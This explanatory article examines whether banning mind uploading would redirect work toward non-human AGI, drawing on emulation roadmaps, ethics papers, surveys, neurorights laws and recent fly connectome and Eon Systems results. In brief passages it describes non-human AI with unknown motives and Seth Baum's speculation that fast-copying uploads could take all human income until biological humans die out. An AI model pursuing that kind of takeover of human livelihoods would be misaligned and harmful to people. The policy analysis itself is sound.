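# Would banning mind uploading push AI development toward non-human general intelligence?

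## Mind uploading, non-human AI and the claim about a ban

Mind uploading is a hypothetical procedure for copying a particular person's mind into a computer, where it would go on thinking, remembering and wanting things much as the person did. It depends on whole brain emulation (or "emulation"), which means running software that reproduces a particular brain's workings closely enough to behave as that brain would. A successful human emulation would produce an emulated person, with the memories and habits of someone who had an ordinary human upbringing. Nobody has made one. Machine intelligence has meanwhile advanced through large models that companies train on text and other data and that copy no particular brain.

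Some people who follow both mind uploading and AI think that if governments banned the copying of human minds, work on machine intelligence would continue but shift toward a form of artificial general intelligence (AGI) whose motives nobody knows. AGI is a machine able to do most intellectual work that people can do. They also think that countries and companies with enough to gain would break the ban anyway. The ban is hypothetical, and the argument combines several separate claims. Judging them requires some knowledge of what uploading involves and of the other ways to build a general intelligence.

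### From a brain to a running program

The usual account of how emulation would work comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap based on a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007. It divides the job into three stages: scanning, translation and simulation. Writers for a general audience still follow the roadmap, as Liu and Writer do in *How to upload a mind in three not so easy steps*, and a group at Carboncopies, an organisation devoted to emulation research, is preparing a revised edition.

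Scanning means recording the brain's physical structure. Technicians would chemically fix the tissue to preserve its fine structure, cut it into pieces small enough to image, and track the pieces closely enough to match each severed fibre with its continuation across the cut. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across or less, and the workshop's rough consensus was that the images would need a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. The roadmap assumes that scanning destroys the brain, because scanning a living brain looked much harder than slicing a dead one.

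Translation turns the images into a model. Software has to correct distortions, fill in lost data, trace every fibre, find the synapses (the junctions where one neuron acts on another), sort the cells into types and estimate how each part behaves. One product of this work is a connectome, a map of a nervous system's neurons and their connections, but an emulation needs much more. Biologists published the wiring of all 302 neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986, and Sandberg and Bostrom noted in 2008 that the field still lacked detailed measurements of how those neurons behave electrically.

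The last stage is to run the model on a computer with enough memory, processing power and internal bandwidth. The model also needs a simulated body and an environment for that body to live in. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Hanson (1994) thought that an uploaded mind without any connection to the world would probably go mad or attempt suicide, though he expected fairly crude eyes and fingers to be enough at first.

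Sandberg and Bostrom define "emulation" mathematically, as a stricter standard than "simulation". Suppose a system has a state x(t) and receives inputs I. A rule f updates the state, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and a rule g produces the output, O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with rules F and G, simulates the first if it starts from a matching state, gets the same inputs and produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if F is also the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A chatbot trained on someone's letters might simulate the writer for a while, but it would not be an emulation, because nothing inside it works the way the writer's brain worked. Brains very plausibly contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny differences grow, so no copy could match a brain exactly for long. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that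 the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise.

According to Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, builders could emulate a brain without a theory of how its intelligence works. They would need a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, and the intelligence should then emerge. Hanson compares this to porting software to a new computer, which a programmer who knows the language can do without knowing how the software does its job. The comparison slightly understates how much the builders would have to understand. Sandberg and Bostrom say that emulation is impossible without some functional understanding, because researchers have to know which data are relevant and how to test the result.

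Emulation also depends on an assumption called scale separation, which is that somewhere between the atom and the whole brain there is a level below which the details can be ignored, much as a programmer can ignore the electric currents inside a chip. In an informal poll, most workshop participants guessed that a model would have to track at least the firing of individual neurons and the changing state of their synapses, and perhaps the ion currents and chemical concentrations inside cells. If no such level exists, emulation is infeasible, and a ban would prohibit something that can't be done anyway.

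### Emulating a brain and uploading a person

Mind uploading, which is often equated with emulation, is emulation meant to carry a specific person's mind over to a computer. In their roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom rank the success criteria for emulation. The lower ones include a parts list and a complete scan. A higher one is a model that behaves like a human brain, but not any particular one. Above that is an individual emulation, which keeps most of the memories and skills of the one brain it came from. Three more demanding criteria are that the emulation can fill a human social role, that it is conscious, and that it is a continuation of the original person. Sandberg and Bostrom set those three aside as too poorly understood to plan for. Mind uploading aims at the last of them, so a technically perfect emulation could still fail as an upload if, as some philosophers hold, the result is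 only a copy and the person is dead.

This dispute about identity matters to the argument about a ban because it affects who would pay for uploading, at least among customers who want to outlive their bodies. It hardly affects how dangerous an emulated person might be, since one with her original's loyalties and grudges would act on them whether or not she counts as the same person.

Research could also stop at partial brain emulation, meaning software that reproduces some of the brain's useful functions but not a person, or the knowledge to build such software. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom listed the retina and a circuit of the visual cortex as early targets, and mentioned in passing that they expected partial results to be useful in pattern recognition and AI. Much of the later disagreement about whether emulation research is safe to pursue comes from that expectation.

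### Three routes to general intelligence

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, divided the main routes to AGI into emulation, brain-inspired AI and AI built from the ground up. Builders of brain-inspired AI, often called neuromorphic AI, study the brain and borrow some of its mechanisms to make something new. Ground-up AI is not modeled on the brain, and Eth described it as programmers thinking up algorithms that yield intelligence. Today's large models belong in this category, though they fit the description loosely, since their makers design a training process and most of the abilities come out of the training. The term "non-human AI" covers everything that people design or train without copying a particular brain, so it includes both brain-inspired and ground-up AI. Non-human AI is currently far ahead of emulation.

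The borders are not sharp. Eth places a simulation of a generic human brain, one that copies nobody, somewhere between emulation and brain-inspired AI. A reader of his forum summary raised another borderline case: a prosthetic extension of the cortex that slowly takes over the functions of an ageing brain until the person exists only in the prosthesis. Someone replied that this would require a detailed understanding of how the brain processes information. Without it, the result might be intelligent but not act like the person, which would make it nearer to brain-inspired AI. Anyone drafting a ban would have to decide whether it covers such a prosthesis.

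The three routes also share many inputs. All of them need computing hardware. Ground-up AI otherwise needs mainly AI research, while brain-inspired AI and emulation both need neuroscience. Brain-inspired AI requires more conceptual understanding of the brain, and emulation more knowledge of its details. Eth adds that emulation probably also needs nanoscale probes that can observe a living brain from inside, because so much of its processing happens within cells. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon named hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience as the three main inputs to emulation, and conceded that all three also speed up brain-like AI. Knowledge or tools from emulation research that help people build non-human AI are usually called spillover.

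Spillover complicates differential technological development, a policy idea that Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002 and that runs through the whole debate. It means trying to change the order in which technologies arrive so that safer or protective ones come first. Nobody may be able to prevent a dangerous technology for good, but it may be possible to get the protection ready a few years before the danger. Because relative speed matters, Eth wants to accelerate emulation only in ways that gain ground on brain-inspired AI, since a push that advanced both equally could deliver the wrong one first. The forum post *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* is more pessimistic. It argues that solving nearly everything about emulation would be a great benefit, but that solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of it would be bad, and that a research programme that makes progress will most likely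 end up in that range. A ban on emulation could also change the order of arrival. If emulation is the safer technology, a ban that worked would do the opposite of what differential technological development recommends, but if the forum post is right, the same ban might be a sensible precaution.

### The claim in four premises

Taken apart, the argument against a ban has four premises:

1. A ban would slow emulation.
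2. The effort that the ban displaced would move to non-human AI.
3. Non-human AI is the more dangerous of the two, because its motives are unknown.
4. Economic and national incentives would make the ban leak, so that it would burden mainly those who comply.

The first three claims together imply that a ban would backfire. The fourth is a separate objection, that the ban would not hold, and someone could accept it while rejecting the other three.

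No single author seems to have put forward all four parts, so this version is a reconstruction from several. The last part is the oldest and goes back to Hanson, who imagined in 1994 that voters would react badly to "machine-people" who competed for their wages, and that politicians might forbid uploading or restrict copying. Without a world government or strong international agreements, he wrote, some country would eventually develop uploads, so a ban would only delay them. Even under a world government, people might upload in secret, perhaps using cryptography to hide the uploads. He thought the delay itself would be harmful, because computers would keep improving and the eventual change would be more sudden and more unequal. If politicians had to act, he preferred that they tax uploads and copies and pay the proceeds to the people who lost out.

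Hanson did not argue that a ban would push effort toward AI, and his assumptions left little room for that argument. His scenario supposes that designing an intelligence is so hard that people learn to port brains first, so researchers displaced by a ban would have no rival technology to work on. The second premise becomes plausible only once non-human AI is an active field, as it is now.

The third premise comes from a later discussion among people worried about AI. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon reported that the vast majority of participants in an informal poll at a 2009 workshop thought emulation would allow a safer path to AGI. In her talk, she called emulations "a relatively known quantity" compared with AIs because they have human values, though she added a "maybe". Eth argued for the same ranking at more length, and *First human upload as AI Nanny*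 credits several other authors with the idea of using human uploads as a limited and safer form of AI. IEET's *Substrate Independence 101* gives a more personal reason, explaining that many supporters of uploading fear being left behind by an AI that rewrites itself.

Salamon and Eth asked whether to speed up emulation, not what would happen if governments banned it. Sandberg (2014) considers policy for the field in *Ethics of brain emulations*, but the paper's abstract discusses how ethical issues, such as the uncertain moral status of emulated animals, should shape responsible development, and it contains no prediction about bans. The second premise therefore has the weakest sourcing of the four, although the conclusion depends on it.

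People can investigate each premise. Whether a ban would slow emulation depends on what the ban covered and how near emulation is. A law could forbid only running an emulated person, or it could also restrict the research that leads to emulation. The Scientific American opinion piece *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* presents a case for holding off on precursor fields such as neuroscience and imaging until people know whether uploading is a good idea, but it also notes that those fields serve medicine and landmine detection.

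The second premise describes what economists would call substitution, in which money, people or demand move from a banned technology to a permitted one. The size of this effect depends on how much of each emulation has to lose, and on whether the people leaving it want what non-human AI offers. A computational neuroscientist might easily find work at an AI laboratory, but it is less obvious what non-human AI would offer someone who hoped to survive death. A ban would also cut off any contribution that emulation research had been making to AI. The premise holds only if substitution adds more to AI development than this lost spillover takes away.

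The third premise raises the questions of whether emulated people would have safer motives than non-human AI and what would happen after emulations arrived. Salamon thought a world with emulations would not be stable, because emulated researchers could design AGI faster than biological ones. Non-human AI would then still arrive, in a second transition. The relevant comparison is therefore between a future in which emulations come first and non-human AI follows, and one in which non-human AI comes first.

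Hanson's two examples of leakage describe separate failures. A country that stays outside an agreement can build emulations openly, and stopping it is a diplomatic problem. A laboratory can also hide its work inside a country with a ban, where the difficulty is detecting it. How often either would happen depends on what a violator stands to gain and how visible the work is.

The first and fourth premises are also in tension. If everyone evaded the ban, it would neither slow emulation nor shift any effort to non-human AI, but if nobody evaded it, the fourth premise would be false. The full claim therefore requires a ban strict enough to drive law-abiding laboratories out of emulation while others continue.

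## What a ban could prohibit, and on what grounds

Emulation involves a series of separate activities, and legislators could ban any one of them without the others. The activity they chose would determine how many researchers had to stop work. Their reasons would matter too, because some grounds for banning emulation apply equally to non-human AI.

### Seven possible targets

The earliest step a law could forbid is preserving brains for later scanning. Someone who hopes to be uploaded after death needs a laboratory to fix the brain chemically soon after the heart stops and store it until scanning improves. Brain banks use similar chemistry to study dementia, so a law could distinguish the two practices only by their purpose.

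A ban on scanning brains at the level of synapses would not affect hospital MRI, whose resolution is far too low. But it would stop researchers who map the brains of flies and mice to learn how the circuits work. A ban on model-building would be even harder to define, because computational neuroscientists routinely build models from anatomical data, and most of them have no interest in uploading anybody.

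Neuron count is a poor guide to which simulations a ban should cover. IBM has simulated a billion neurons with 10 trillion synapses, but in a fairly simplified form and without much of a real brain's structure. Rodney Cotterill's CyberChild had only 21 neurons in each region, but it linked many regions into a fairly complex network. A size limit would prohibit IBM's simulation and allow CyberChild, even though CyberChild arguably has more in common with an organism.

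The remaining targets concern what people do with a finished model. A law could forbid people to run an emulated animal or person, or to sell an emulated person's labour. It could also forbid courts and officials to grant an emulated person legal standing.

| Target of the ban | What would stay legal | Other research it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving brains for later scanning | Scanning and modelling animal brains, or human tissue from surgery | Brain banks that store tissue to study disease |
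| Scanning at synapse level | MRI, recordings from living brains, models based on existing scans | Circuit mapping in flies and mice, and some medical microscopy |
| Building models from scans | Storing and publishing scans, and AI that uses no brain data | Much of computational neuroscience and some brain-inspired AI |
| Running animal emulations | Experiments on live animals, and models that nobody runs | Simulated worms and flies, including any meant to replace live animals |
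| Running a human emulation | All the preparation, up to a finished model that nobody switches on | Very little today; later, perhaps generic human brain models and cortical prostheses |
| Selling an emulated person's labour | Running emulations for research, or so that someone can outlive her body | None directly, though commercial funding would shrink |
| Granting an emulated person legal standing | Making, running, copying and owning emulations | None |

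The bans near the top of the table would slow emulation most, but they would also do the most damage to ordinary neuroscience. They would slow brain-inspired AI somewhat, because it draws on the same research, but would not affect large models trained on text. A ban on running human emulations would do much less damage. It would displace almost nobody at present, because nobody can run one, and it could affect today's research only by discouraging investors and students who care about eventually running one.

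Denying emulated people legal standing might encourage emulation. If the law treats an emulated person as property, her owner can copy her and keep everything she earns, which makes her more profitable than an employee with rights.

### Suffering in software

Researchers would probably emulate animals before people, so the possible suffering of software mice is likely to come up first. Sandberg's 2014 paper proposed a "principle of assuming the most". As BioEdge reports it, people should presume that an emulated animal may have every mental property of the real one, and should treat it with the same care. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he says that people are unlikely to agree on whether software can suffer and will have no easy way to prove it, so he favors caution. If pinching a live mouse's tail is cruel, he thinks pinching an emulated mouse's simulated tail comes from the same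 cruel impulse.

This principle leads to rules like those for animal laboratories, and Sandberg does not want to end emulation experiments. In an article carried by MacSurfer, he suggests that anyone who knows enough to create a digital brain capable of suffering should know enough to bypass its pain centres. That may be too hopeful, because builders who copy a brain without fully understanding it might copy some forms of distress without recognising them. His other suggestion, simulated painkillers, requires less understanding, since doctors used painkillers long before anyone knew how they worked.

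The philosopher Thomas Metzinger goes much further in *Artificial Suffering* (2021), calling for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He calls such research "synthetic phenomenology". He argues that nobody should risk a dramatic and irreversible increase in suffering without very good reasons. Science has no good theory of consciousness and no account of suffering that applies to all kinds of hardware, so nobody can calculate the risk, and he considers it unethical to run an incalculable risk on this scale. New evidence could end the ban early or extend it beyond 2050. He wants funding for research to supply that evidence, though he admits that the research might itself produce the first artificial suffering.

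According to Metzinger, a system can suffer only if it meets four conditions. It must be conscious. It must have a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences the suffering as its own. It must be able to represent a state as bad, as when something thwarts its preferences. And it must be unable to recognise its self-model as a model, a property Metzinger calls transparency, by analogy with a window, which people look through without noticing.

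The designers of a non-human AI could in principle leave out one of the conditions for suffering, for instance by giving the system a self-model that it can recognise as a model. People who emulate a brain have much less freedom to do this, because a faithful copy of a person should include whatever made that person able to suffer. If computers can support consciousness, emulating a human brain is probably one of the surest ways to create suffering in a computer.

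But Metzinger's ban would also cover non-human AI that might become conscious. If governments enforced it evenly, it would block some of the AI work that displaced emulation researchers might otherwise take up. The word "knowingly" could weaken this effect. Many people who want to copy human brains hope to produce a conscious mind, while a company that trains a large model can claim it doesn't expect the model to be conscious. A ban with that wording might therefore mainly restrict emulation, even though it was meant to apply more broadly.

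Metzinger's conclusion also depends on a value judgement, since he puts reducing suffering ahead of increasing happiness. Someone who weighs the two equally would have to count the good lives that emulated people might lead, which would make the case for a ban much less clear. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) objects that his argument is unsound as it stands because it rests on a category error. Metzinger can partly answer this, because he claims only that nobody knows whether machines will become conscious.

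Another question is whether deleting an emulation would be wrong. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) considers the possibility that physics limits how well anyone can predict a biological brain, because the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics forbids perfect copies of an unknown quantum state. No such limit applies to a digital emulation. The essay suggests that emulations could therefore differ from people in moral status, and that this could guide how people treat them even if nobody ever learns whether they are conscious. Deleting an emulation might then be less serious if it has a backup, but pain would be just as bad for an emulation with a backup as for one without.

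*Sims and Vulnerability* treats protecting emulated minds mainly as a problem of institutional design, and favours several competing institutions over one central authority. This approach suits licensing and inspection better than a worldwide ban, and it assumes that emulations will exist.

### The risk of death, and the risk to everyone else

Some objections to uploading concern the person who uploads. In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* (2011), the philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that uploading would be irrational even for people who are fairly confident that computers can think. The futurist Ray Kurzweil expects uploaded minds to be conscious, while the philosopher John Searle holds that computers only manipulate symbols without understanding them. Agar reasons that a person who uploads survives with a greatly enhanced mind if Kurzweil is right, but dies and is replaced by an unconscious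 program if Searle is right. People who refuse to upload stay alive in either case and can still have enhancements that leave the biological brain intact.

The argument compares expected values. Let p be the probability that Searle is right, G what a person gains if uploading works, and L what she loses if it kills her. Uploading is a bad bet when pL is greater than (1 − p)G. Agar's example is someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that Searle is right. For her, uploading is a bad bet if the loss is more than four times the gain. Agar thinks the loss will be very large, because medicine may have extended healthy life by centuries by the time anyone can upload. He concedes that the choice looks different for someone about to die of cancer, who has very little to lose.

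The same concession limits how far the argument can justify a law. The argument is a reasonable case against destructive scans of healthy people but a weak one against scanning people who are dying, and it hardly applies to brains preserved after death. Agar is writing about which choice is prudent, and governments let adults take many imprudent risks. If he is also right that people offered the choice will see the danger, few healthy people would volunteer, so a ban would prevent few scans. On research policy, he does conclude that if uploading is a bad bet, AI researchers should be encouraged to avoid the more dangerous paths, so he would welcome some redirection of effort, at least within AI.

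Seth Baum, who wrote the opinion piece in Scientific American, worries more about the people who do not upload. Uploads might run much faster than biological brains and copy themselves many times, so even one could become a vast population. He expects that they would find ways to take all the income from biological humans, who would die out unless the uploads chose to support them. If the uploads were also unconscious, the world would lose the experiences that make life worth living. This fear is nearly the opposite of Metzinger's worry that artificial minds will have feelings.

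Baum sees a case for holding off on neuroscience and imaging but does not recommend it, because he thinks their near-term benefits probably outweigh the risks. He allows that some lines of research may eventually need restriction, and warns that it could be too late to decide what to do once the technology exists. He also counts progress in AI among the benefits of neuroscience, though people who fear spillover into non-human AI would consider that progress a drawback.

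### Does game theory support a ban on cloning brains?

The economist Ismail calls more directly for legal limits in *Political economy of superhuman AI* (2022). He claims to prove that no superhuman AI can exist if three conditions hold. He concludes from this that governments should strictly regulate the digital "cloning" of human brains and deny any superhuman AI access to brains. He also wants AI research to be widely accessible.

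Under the first condition, "Freedom of the Mind", the machine may not clone the human player's brain to predict her decisions. Under the second, "Access", she can read the machine's source code and take its strategy as given. Under the third, "Rationality", she then chooses whichever reply gives her the best outcome. Ismail defines a superhuman machine as one that outperforms her in at least one game, that she never outperforms in any game, and whose play experts never judge to be below average.

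By that definition, losing one game is enough to show that a machine is not superhuman, and Ismail's example is the centipede game. Two players take turns choosing whether to continue or stop. The total payoff grows each time someone continues, but at every point the player whose turn it is does better by stopping than by letting the other player stop next. Two perfectly rational players who reasoned backwards from the last move would stop at once. In experiments, people mostly continue for some time in games of this type and earn more as a result. By Ismail's formula, in a game with ten decision points, a machine that stops on its first move more than 75% of the time earns less than 4.5 on average, and he treats anything under 5 as below-average play. To avoid that, the machine has to continue fairly often. The human, who has read its code, then picks the most profitable moment to stop and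 finishes ahead.

The proof barely supports the advice about brains. It shows at most that a machine would lose one unusual game to an opponent who had read its code. The same machine could still be better than anyone at designing weapons or persuading voters, and failing to meet Ismail's definition would not make it less dangerous.

Even if three conditions together rule out superhuman AI, breaking one of them does not necessarily bring it about. Ismail says only that, without Freedom of the Mind, a machine that outperforms people in every game can't be ruled out. He accepts that the theorem also fails if people cannot read the machine's code. A country that banned brain cloning while its AI companies kept their code secret would therefore get no protection from the theorem.

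The proof probably doesn't need Freedom of the Mind. Ismail uses it to show that the machine's strategy is not a best reply to the human's. He reasons that if both players were making best replies, the game would end on the first move, which he has already excluded. That reasoning holds whether or not anyone has cloned a brain. Even if the condition matters, the threat to the human player is that the machine can predict her, and a large model might learn to do that from her messages without scanning her brain. His argument therefore gives no reason to restrict emulation more tightly than non-human AI.

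### Who condemns uploading

Public opinion affects which bans politicians might pass, though it doesn't justify a ban. In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (2018), Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues gave 952 people a story about a scientist who replaces his neurons one by one with tiny machines, collapses, and wakes up inside a computer. Participants then rated his conduct, including, in the first study, whether it should be illegal. The samples were 268 Americans recruited online, two groups of visitors to a Finnish library (160 and 221 people), and 303 members of Finnish student associations.

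In all four studies, people who cared more about moral purity (agreeing, for example, that chastity is an important virtue) condemned the scientist more, while science fiction fans condemned him less. The effects were modest. In the American sample, each extra point on the seven-point purity scale went with 0.25 points more disapproval. In the student sample, it went with 0.14 points less approval, and the final model, which also included science fiction interest and sensitivity to sexual disgust, explained only 9% of the variation. The researchers also varied whether the mind went into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain, and found no significant difference. This suggests that people who disapprove object to moving a mind at all.

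Laakasuo and colleagues also report that people who condemn suicide were more accepting of uploading. That result is hard to interpret because the paper describes higher scores on the suicide scale as approval in one place and treats them as condemnation elsewhere. People who feared death more were also more accepting of uploading, but this link was no longer statistically significant once the model included disgust.

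A later survey of 1,007 English-speaking adults by Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021), in *The dark path to eternal life*, found more approval of mind uploading among people high in Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others for personal gain, but no such link for psychopathy. The result gives some support to the worry that the first people to upload might be unusually ruthless, though approving of uploading in a story is very different from volunteering to be scanned. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* reports that approval was lowest among people who believe in a soul or an afterlife and also feel strongly that their lives matter. Its sample was also 1,007 people, so it may draw on the same survey and should not count as independent confirmation.

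A ban motivated by this kind of discomfort would probably prohibit copying human minds and leave other machine intelligence alone. Large models do not move anyone's mind out of a body, so someone who objects to uploading on grounds of purity has no obvious reason to object to them. Such a ban would be much closer to the one-sided ban in the original claim than Metzinger's moratorium is.

### Laws that already touch emulation

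No statute in force appears to ban emulation by name, but several existing laws would affect it. The most restrictive is probably homicide law. If scanning destroys the brain, a laboratory that scanned a living person would be killing her, even if it then ran an emulation of her. Her consent would generally be no defence, and legislatures that allow assisted dying intended it for gravely ill patients, not for brain scanning. In practice, the law already limits destructive scanning to people who have died.

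Neurorights laws protect people's brains and the data devices collect from them. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information derived from it, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the company Emotiv to delete a former senator's brain data. Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut passed similar measures in 2025. The Colorado and California laws define neural data as information from measurements of nervous system activity. These two laws may not cover a synapse-level scan of a preserved brain, because the scan records structure and dead tissue has no activity to measure. Such a scan could reveal more about a person than anything a headset records.

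Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws between 2022 and 2024 that deny legal personhood to artificial intelligence, and legislators in Ohio introduced a bill to do the same in 2025. The three laws do not stop anyone from building or running an emulation. If a court decided that "artificial intelligence" included a copied human mind, an emulated person in one of those three states would have no claim to wages and could not sue someone who copied or deleted her.

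The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as decisions. An emulated person at work would plausibly fit that definition, and her employer might then have duties under the Act, although the Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research. The EU's directive on animal experiments covers live vertebrates and cephalopods, so it would place no duties on a laboratory that ran an emulated mouse, however closely the emulation resembled the original animal.

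## How close emulation and non-human AI are

A ban on emulation this year would affect a very small field. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation. Even counting people in overlapping parts of neuroscience, hardware and software, the total is probably no more than 5,000. Researchers have wiring maps of whole worms and flies and of tiny pieces of mouse and human brain, but they have not faithfully emulated any animal.

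### Worms, flies and a piece of a mouse

The figures below come from Zanichelli and colleagues, with the 2026 fly maps added. An emulation needs data on both the brain's wiring and its activity.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped at synapse level | Neurons recorded individually in a living brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | All of it, in several individuals | About half |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading under way | About 80%, but too slowly to catch single signals |
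| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Brain and nerve cord, in both sexes | Many, but the deeper cells blur together |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, roughly 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million, all in the cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the brain | Hundreds |

The worm is the best test of how useful a wiring map is, because biologists have had the worm's map since 1986. OpenWorm, a volunteer project, has been trying to build a complete digital worm since 2011. Its model can crawl, but it can't yet learn or find its way by smell. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals pass from the simulated neurons to the body but not back. A more recent model, BAAIWorm (2024), responds to its surroundings and reproduces the worm's zigzag path. Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on the problem,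 says in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that nobody has emulated the worm's brain activity. He concludes that a wiring diagram doesn't contain enough information to simulate a brain.

Brain mapping has progressed much faster. FlyWire, the first complete wiring diagram of an adult fly's brain, came out in 2024 and maps the brain of a female. It was built from 21 million microscope images, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). In June 2026, *Nature* published a map that also covers the nerve cord, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*. The nerve cord is the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord and turns the brain's commands into movements of the legs and wings.

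A map of the male fly's central nervous system followed on 3 September 2026, covering all 166,000 neurons of the brain and nerve cord (Live Science, *New map of a male fly central nervous system*). Software did much of the tracing, but the reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* from MRC LMB, one of the laboratories that made the map.

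In mice, the largest dense reconstruction is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex that the MICrONS project published in 2025. It contains about 120,000 neurons, nearly as many as a whole fly brain, and software detected 523 million synapses in it. People have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. The researchers also recorded activity from neurons in the same tissue while the mouse was alive, so they can compare what a cell did with how it was connected. Zanichelli and colleagues call such datasets exceptionally rare.

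### Why a connectome is not an emulation

An electron microscope shows where neurons touch, but very little about which receptors sit at a synapse or which ion channels a cell has. These determine how strongly one neuron drives another and how readily each neuron fires. Modellers have to estimate their effects numerically, and quite different sets of values can produce similar activity. A model that matches a recording may therefore still have the wrong values.

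Randi and colleagues (2023, summarised in Zanichelli et al.) used light to switch on individual neurons in a worm's head and measured how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often did not follow the routes that the wiring predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with.

Some of this chemical signalling is slow. Neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that neurons release, can change a circuit's behaviour for seconds to hours, and biologists have found 461 matching pairs of peptide and receptor in the worm. Such signals are part of why a hungry animal reacts to food differently from a full one. Most models omit these signals. Most also omit learning, because a connectome records the synapses at one moment but not the rules by which they change. An emulated person without those rules might remember her childhood but could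 not form lasting memories of anything after the scan.

Computing power is a less serious obstacle than these missing data. In 2024 a group at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. The group had no wiring diagram, so they extrapolated the connections from an MRI scan of one of the researchers, as Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes, and gave each neuron far fewer synapses than a real one has. The simulation is therefore not a copy of any particular person's brain.

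### What Eon Systems copied from a fly

On 8 March 2026 the founder of Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. A video showed a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean its antennae and then eating. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, claimed "91% behavior accuracy" for it. Two days later the company published a longer technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (Eon Systems, 2026), which makes much more modest claims and does not repeat that figure.

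The brain model takes its wiring from FlyWire, a map of a real fly's brain with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. It sets the strength of each connection by counting synapses. Software inferred from microscope images which neurotransmitter each neuron releases, and therefore whether it excites or inhibits its targets. The virtual body has 87 joints and is based on an X-ray scan of a real fly.

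Most of the rest is modelling. Every neuron follows the same simple rule, called leaky integrate-and-fire. It adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge, and fires if the total reaches a threshold. The walking comes from a separate controller that researchers trained to imitate walking flies. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. Eon reads only a handful of them, including two that steer and one that sets the forward speed. The company says that how strongly each one affects the body was "somewhat arbitrarily chosen by hand". The simulated visual system runs, but Eon calls its activity "decorative" because it barely influences what the fly does. Hunger, hormones and learning are largely missing.

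Eon compares this arrangement to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. The comparison is fair, but it also shows that the brain model had to produce little of the behaviour in the video. The brain model can signal the body to walk, but the controller generates the walking movements.

Two weeks later Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her team showed why a walking fly is weak evidence. They connected a simulated worm nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained the combination to walk using deep reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. It walked, even though worms have no legs. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus says in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network attached to the fly body this way might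 walk too. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, conceded that "this is not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model.

The criticism may not fit Eon's method exactly. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning to join the parts, while the company says it used imitation learning for the body and hand-picked the links between body and brain. But even by the company's account, a trained controller stood between the brain model and the legs, as in Brunton's experiment, so the walking is still weak evidence that the brain model is right.

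Better evidence comes from the 2024 brain model that Eon reused, which Shiu and colleagues developed before it had a body. When they activated its sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through the copied wiring to the neurons that control feeding, and the pattern agreed reasonably well with recordings from real flies. So the wiring carries information about some simple reflexes. An obvious next test would be to scramble the connections and see which behaviours remain. Eon says its results don't prove that structure alone can recover everything a fly does.

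### The price of a mouse brain, and of a human one

Asimov Press reports that the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, estimated in 2023 that a complete mouse connectome could take up to 17 years to produce. Imaging would cost $200–300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Paying people to correct the software's mistakes would cost another $7–21 billion, nearly all of the total.

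Asimov Press now puts the job at about $100 million and five years, because of three techniques:

- **Expansion microscopy.** Technicians soak the tissue in a polymer that swells it to as much as 20 times its normal size, so that ordinary light microscopes can show connections that used to require electron microscopes.
- **Protein barcodes.** The non-profit E11 Bio makes each neuron produce its own combination of proteins, which show up as a distinct colour. Software can then match two pieces of the same neuron across a gap.
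- **PATHFINDER.** This is an AI system from Google Research that traces neurons and checks the tracing, at about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour.

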